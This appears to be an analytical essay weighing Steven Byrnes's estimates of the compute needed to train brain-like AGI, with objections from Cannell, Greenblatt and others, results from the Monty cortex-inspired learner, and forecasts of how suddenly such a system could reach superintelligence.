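In June 2024 Byrnes added two corrections. A reader had reminded him of Kim Peek, who reportedly memorised at least 9,000 books, so he raised his limit from 10 gigabytes to 100. That is too much for the card's memory, though a single B300 could hold it. He had also confused the knowledge a learner ends up with with the capacity it needs while learning, when it may have to track many possible explanations that turn out to be wrong. He kept his original probabilities, partly because he thinks fewer than 1% of the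 brain's signals serve that purpose.

Cannell, who had proposed the scale for comparing brains and machines, objected that the card reaches its rated speed only on dense matrix multiplication. The brain's connections are sparse, so a dense matrix representing them would need about 10^15 entries, most of them zero. Updating them 100 times a second would take 10^17 FLOP/s. Even without the zeros, the computation would need about one byte from memory for every operation, or 10^14 bytes a second, which would take 100 cards. Cannell estimated that training would take about 1,000 GPUs, because of memory rather than speed.

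Compression wouldn't solve this, in Cannell's view, because a compact network has to use all its parameters at every step, while a larger and sparser one uses only a few. Byrnes replied that if the brain's size saved computation, a thought should take less computation in a brain than in GPT-3. He put one pass forwards and backwards through GPT-3 at 3 × 10^11 FLOP. A tenth of the cortex, thinking for 0.3 seconds, uses ten times as much:

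0.1 × 10^14 FLOP/s × 0.3 seconds = 3 × 10^12 FLOP

But the usual formula of six FLOP per parameter gives about 10^12 FLOP for GPT-3's two passes, which reduces the gap to a factor of three. The brain's figure is uncertain by far more than that. Cannell thought the two figures were roughly equal, and that the brain's size let it learn from perhaps 100 times less language.

Cannell's point about memory seems right for any program that keeps the brain's connections, but Byrnes answers that a good program wouldn't keep them. Nobody can settle this without knowing the algorithm. The plausible range runs from one card to about 1,000. That difference matters a great deal for controlling who can build such a system, but even 1,000 cards would be a small expense for an AI company.

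### From running costs to training costs

In 2023, Byrnes pointed out that raising someone to be a competent 20-year-old engineer takes about 20 times the computation of a year's work by that engineer. Karnofsky had estimated the same ratio for AI systems at several hundred million, about seven orders of magnitude higher. Carl Shulman explains the gap by arguing that, under the Chinchilla scaling law, a brain-sized network should learn for millions of years, but early humans died long before that. Byrnes doubts that the law applies to brains.

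In *Foom & Doom 1* (2025), he gave a more definite figure. He guessed that training a brain-like AGI from scratch would take 1,000 times less compute than developers were using for language models in 2022. His reference point is GPT-4:

2 × 10^25 FLOP ÷ 1,000 = 2 × 10^22 FLOP

That is an inefficiency factor of 0.02. It follows from his estimate of the compute needed to run the system, since 20 years at 10^13 to 10^14 FLOP/s comes to between 6 × 10^21 and 6 × 10^22 FLOP. He can therefore reach it by assuming the low end of Carlsmith's inputs and neurons that need very little compute, without the unexplained factor of 100.

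At 2026 rental prices, 2 × 10^22 FLOP costs between $40,000 and $120,000. Ten H100s at their peak 16-bit speed would take 23 days, close to the couple of weeks that Byrnes expects. A single RTX 4090 at 8.3 × 10^13 FLOP/s would take more than seven years. Byrnes thought one card might take many months, but that would require lower precision or a more efficient algorithm.

### What the learner would have to inherit

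These figures cover one lifetime and leave out whatever evolution contributed. Byrnes thinks this is reasonable because, in his view, the cortex starts out more or less random and learns in much the same way everywhere, with help from the thalamus and basal ganglia. A mostly innate steering system trains the cortex with signals such as pain, hunger and curiosity, which work like the rewards in reinforcement learning. The steering system is small, so it should add little to the compute needed to run the whole system.

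Designing a brain-like learning algorithm could still take a lot of compute if engineers had to repeat part of evolution's search. Byrnes expects a small team to find the right architecture and settings by trial and error. If his training estimate is correct, the team could try many designs that fail, because 1,000 full-length runs would take only as much compute as training GPT-4 did.

A commenter who had built models of the basal ganglia suspected that Byrnes was looking in the wrong part of the brain for what language models lack. The commenter thought the cortex builds a predictive model of the world much as a transformer does, and that the missing parts are those beneath the cortex. If so, developers could add equivalents of those parts to a language model, and training would take about as much compute as it does now.

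### From obscure to superhuman

In *Foom & Doom 1*, Byrnes expects a brain-like system to go within two years from seeming irrelevant to superintelligence, meaning AI that reasons much better and faster than people in nearly every field. He thinks this would take up to 30 person-years of research. In the *AI 2027* scenario, the equivalent figure for language models is millions of person-years.

His reason is that language models learn by imitating human writing, which makes them useful early, but he thinks they then struggle to go beyond what people already know. A brain-like learner would have to build its own understanding, as AlphaZero did by playing against itself, and for most of its development it would be worse than a language model. By the time it could do intellectual work that language models can't, it would have nearly all its parts. Developers could then make it larger and faster,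 and run many copies. If they got stuck, they could look for the missing tricks in some 100,000 neuroscience papers.

Ryan Greenblatt gave the most detailed reply. He argued that developers will have a poor version of the algorithm before they have a good one, and that they can make up for its faults with more compute. He expects someone to automate large parts of AI research on a big cluster more than a year before anyone can train a superintelligence on a gaming card. One existing cluster, Colossus 2, could perform a brain's lifetime of computation in 28 minutes, so training a learner 1,000 times less efficient than a brain would take about 19 days.

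Greenblatt also thinks removing that thousandfold inefficiency would take a while. Go programs spent years within the human range, and he estimates that getting from a skilled player's level to far beyond the best human took 30 to 300 times more compute. He expects developers to combine the new algorithm with imitation of human text, which would make it useful sooner and make its progress smoother.

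Byrnes answered that imitation would get in the way. If Alice doesn't understand something Bob says, she learns more by asking him what he means than by automatically repeating it. In *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026), Byrnes argued that people overstate the long series of efficiency gains in language models, and that the real gains came from these models' dependence on data and compute. He therefore thinks a brain-like system wouldn't need to go through the same process.

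Another commenter argued that evolution found the brain's algorithm in small steps, each of which had to be useful, so an incomplete version should be useful too. Byrnes can accept this and still expect people to ignore early versions, because a system with a rat's abilities would have little commercial value compared with a language model. Greenblatt's point about scale is harder for Byrnes to answer, because his scenario requires that no well-funded developer tries the algorithm on a large cluster while it is still inefficient.

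Greenblatt gave about a 3% chance that a team with less computing power than 32 H100s would go from unimpressive results to superintelligence in under two weeks, ahead of any better-equipped group. Byrnes allows up to two years for that transition, so this estimate covers only part of his scenario. Greenblatt also gave about a 10% chance that, before AI can fully automate AI research, there would be a sudden jump worth at least two years of ordinary progress.

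### Monty, a learner modelled on the cortex

Jeff Hawkins, whose outlook Byrnes drew on to explain his 2021 assumptions, now has a working system. The Thousand Brains Project began at Numenta, the company Hawkins co-founded, and is now an independent non-profit that the Gates Foundation partly funds. In *The Thousand Brains Project*, Clay, Leadholm and Hawkins (2024) call the project's principles fundamentally different from those of deep learning.

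The system is called Monty, after the neuroscientist Vernon Mountcastle, who proposed that the cortex consists of many copies of one unit, the cortical column. Each of Monty's learning modules gets data from a small patch of an object's surface at a time. It stores what the sensor detects, and where, in coordinates fixed to the object. To recognise an object, Monty moves the sensor and adds up the evidence for each combination of object, position and rotation. Monty learns mostly by storing more points, which leaves earlier knowledge intact, whereas training a neural network changes all its weights and can overwrite what it learned before.

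In *Thousand-Brains Systems*, Leadholm, Clay and colleagues (2025) tested Monty on 77 simulated household objects after showing it each one at 14 rotations. It identified 98.6% at familiar rotations and 93% at new ones. It still identified 73% at new rotations with noise added and every object coloured the same blue. After seeing each object only once, Monty identified about half, compared with about 30% for a vision transformer (an image network built like a language model) trained from scratch on the same views.

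Monty's training took about 34,000 times fewer FLOP than that transformer's. It took 528 million times fewer than training a transformer that had first learned from 14 million pictures, the only one that matched Monty's accuracy. That network has 86 million parameters, divides each picture into 196 patches and went through the pictures 90 times:

6 × (8.6 × 10^7) × 196 × (14 million × 90) ≈ 1.3 × 10^20 FLOP

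Monty therefore used about 2 × 10^11 FLOP, which the brain performs in a quarter of a millisecond by Carlsmith's central estimate.

The larger ratio overstates Monty's advantage, because the pretrained network had learned more than 21,000 categories and Monty had learned 77 objects. Monty's designers also gave it three-dimensional coordinates, while the transformer had to learn geometry from pictures. The compute Monty needs for recognition grows in proportion to the number of objects it has learned. Leadholm and colleagues have yet to extend Monty to moving objects with complex behaviour, objects made of other objects, or actions that change the world.

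The result shows that a different learning rule can require very little computation when people choose a suitable structure for the task. But the task is too small for us to infer much about how much computation a childhood takes. At the same amount of computation per object, Monty could learn a million objects with about three seconds' worth of the brain's computation, so most of what a brain computes in 20 years must be for something else. According to the theory behind Monty, people also store abstract ideas, including mathematics, in such coordinates. A system that learned mathematics this way would be much better evidence for Byrnes's claim.

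Other theories of the cortex are no further along. Byrnes wrote in 2025 that there were dozens, that they contradicted one another, and that the simulations supporting some of them were toy models. Most other work on learning from less data, such as BabyLM and Q Labs' contest, uses deep learning. Shapira says in *The Man Who Might SOLVE AI Alignment* that Byrnes works on the safety of brain-like AGI at the Astera Institute. Byrnes avoids publishing ideas that might help someone build it, so readers can't check some of the reasons for his confidence.

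### What language models have done to the 2021 assumptions

In 2021 Byrnes assumed that the brain's learning algorithm is fundamentally different from deep learning. Cannell thinks language models and the brain's language areas mostly compute the same things. One study he cites found that the order of the layers in GPT-2 XL, an OpenAI model from 2019, corresponds to the order of activity in the brain's language areas.

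Byrnes answers with a thought experiment about vision. Suppose the visual cortex worked like a convolutional network, which applies the same small filters all over an image, but scientists knew only about networks that connect everything to everything. They would find similar features in similar layers and wrongly conclude that the cortex was one of these networks. The main clue to their mistake would be that the cortex learned from far less data. This is a good reply because the studies compare what two systems have learned and provide little evidence about how they learned it. The studies also leave the difference in data between people and language models unexplained.

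A commenter on *Foom & Doom 1* pointed out that several alternatives to the transformer perform about as well, and none much better. This suggests that scale matters more than design, but all of these models learn by gradient descent on similar text, so comparing them doesn't test a different learning rule.

Byrnes's argument also assumed that nobody would reach transformative AI by another route first, an assumption that now looks much less secure. In June 2026 he added a note to *AI doom from an LLM-plateau-ist perspective* (2023), saying that he basically stood by it but regretted the word "plateau". He wrote that language models might keep improving at some things, as chess engines do, but would always be bad at others that transformative AI needs.

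Byrnes predicted in *Foom & Doom 1* that language models would remain a convenience for researchers, like programming tools, and never become anything like autonomous researchers. That now looks doubtful. By August 2026, on Anthropic's own index, Claude was leading about a quarter of the company's measured AI research and development, though under human supervision. The same essay used the Riemann hypothesis, then unsolved despite a $1 million prize, to show that a simple idea can stay undiscovered for a long time. In November 2026, as Exame reported, Levent Alpöge used Claude to prove it. The example still shows that a problem can go unsolved for a long time. But Byrnes's own test of what these models can't do is founding a company and building it up to $1 billion a year in revenue without human help. That takes years of varied decisions, which no proof checker can verify.

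### Whether AI finds the algorithm first

Byrnes doubts that language models will discover the next paradigm by themselves, and says he isn't sure he would care if they did, because he mainly worries about what happens afterwards. But his own cost estimate makes such a discovery more likely. If a full training run costs $100,000, the nearly $10 billion that Anthropic spent on compute and infrastructure in one quarter would buy almost 100,000 runs. Good ideas would then be much scarcer than chips, and language models could propose and test a great many.

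If unfinished versions of the algorithm look as unimpressive as Byrnes expects, researchers and automated searches would have little evidence of which ideas were getting closer. That would make the breakthrough hard to find as well as sudden.

Scott Alexander (2026) expects the large laboratories to be involved in any case. In *New Paradigms Won't Save You*, he argues that they will try new ideas as soon as larger language models stop paying off, and can immediately supply enough compute to train models the size of a human brain. To estimate when, he uses Lindy's law, a rule of thumb by which the wait for the next advance depends on the time since the last one:

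chance of another within t years = t ÷ (t + years since the last)

The transformer is nine years old, so the rule gives a 25% chance of something equally important within three years and a 50% chance within nine. For an advance as big as deep learning, which he dates to 2010, it gives a 25% chance within about five years. He thinks such advances will come sooner than this because the number of researchers is growing and AI will help them. But the rule covers any advance of that size, and only some would be the brain's algorithm or anything that needs as little compute, so the probability of Byrnes's scenario must be lower than these figures. In 2025, Byrnes guessed it would take 5 to 25 years.

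One commenter on *Foom & Doom 1* put the chance of AGI within ten years at about 20% even if progress with language models stalls, partly because researchers can now afford many experiments that each use a human lifetime of computation. The commenter estimated that amount at 3 × 10^23 FLOP and its price at $200,000. At October 2026 rental prices, the same computation costs between $800,000 and $1.7 million, which a start-up could still afford.
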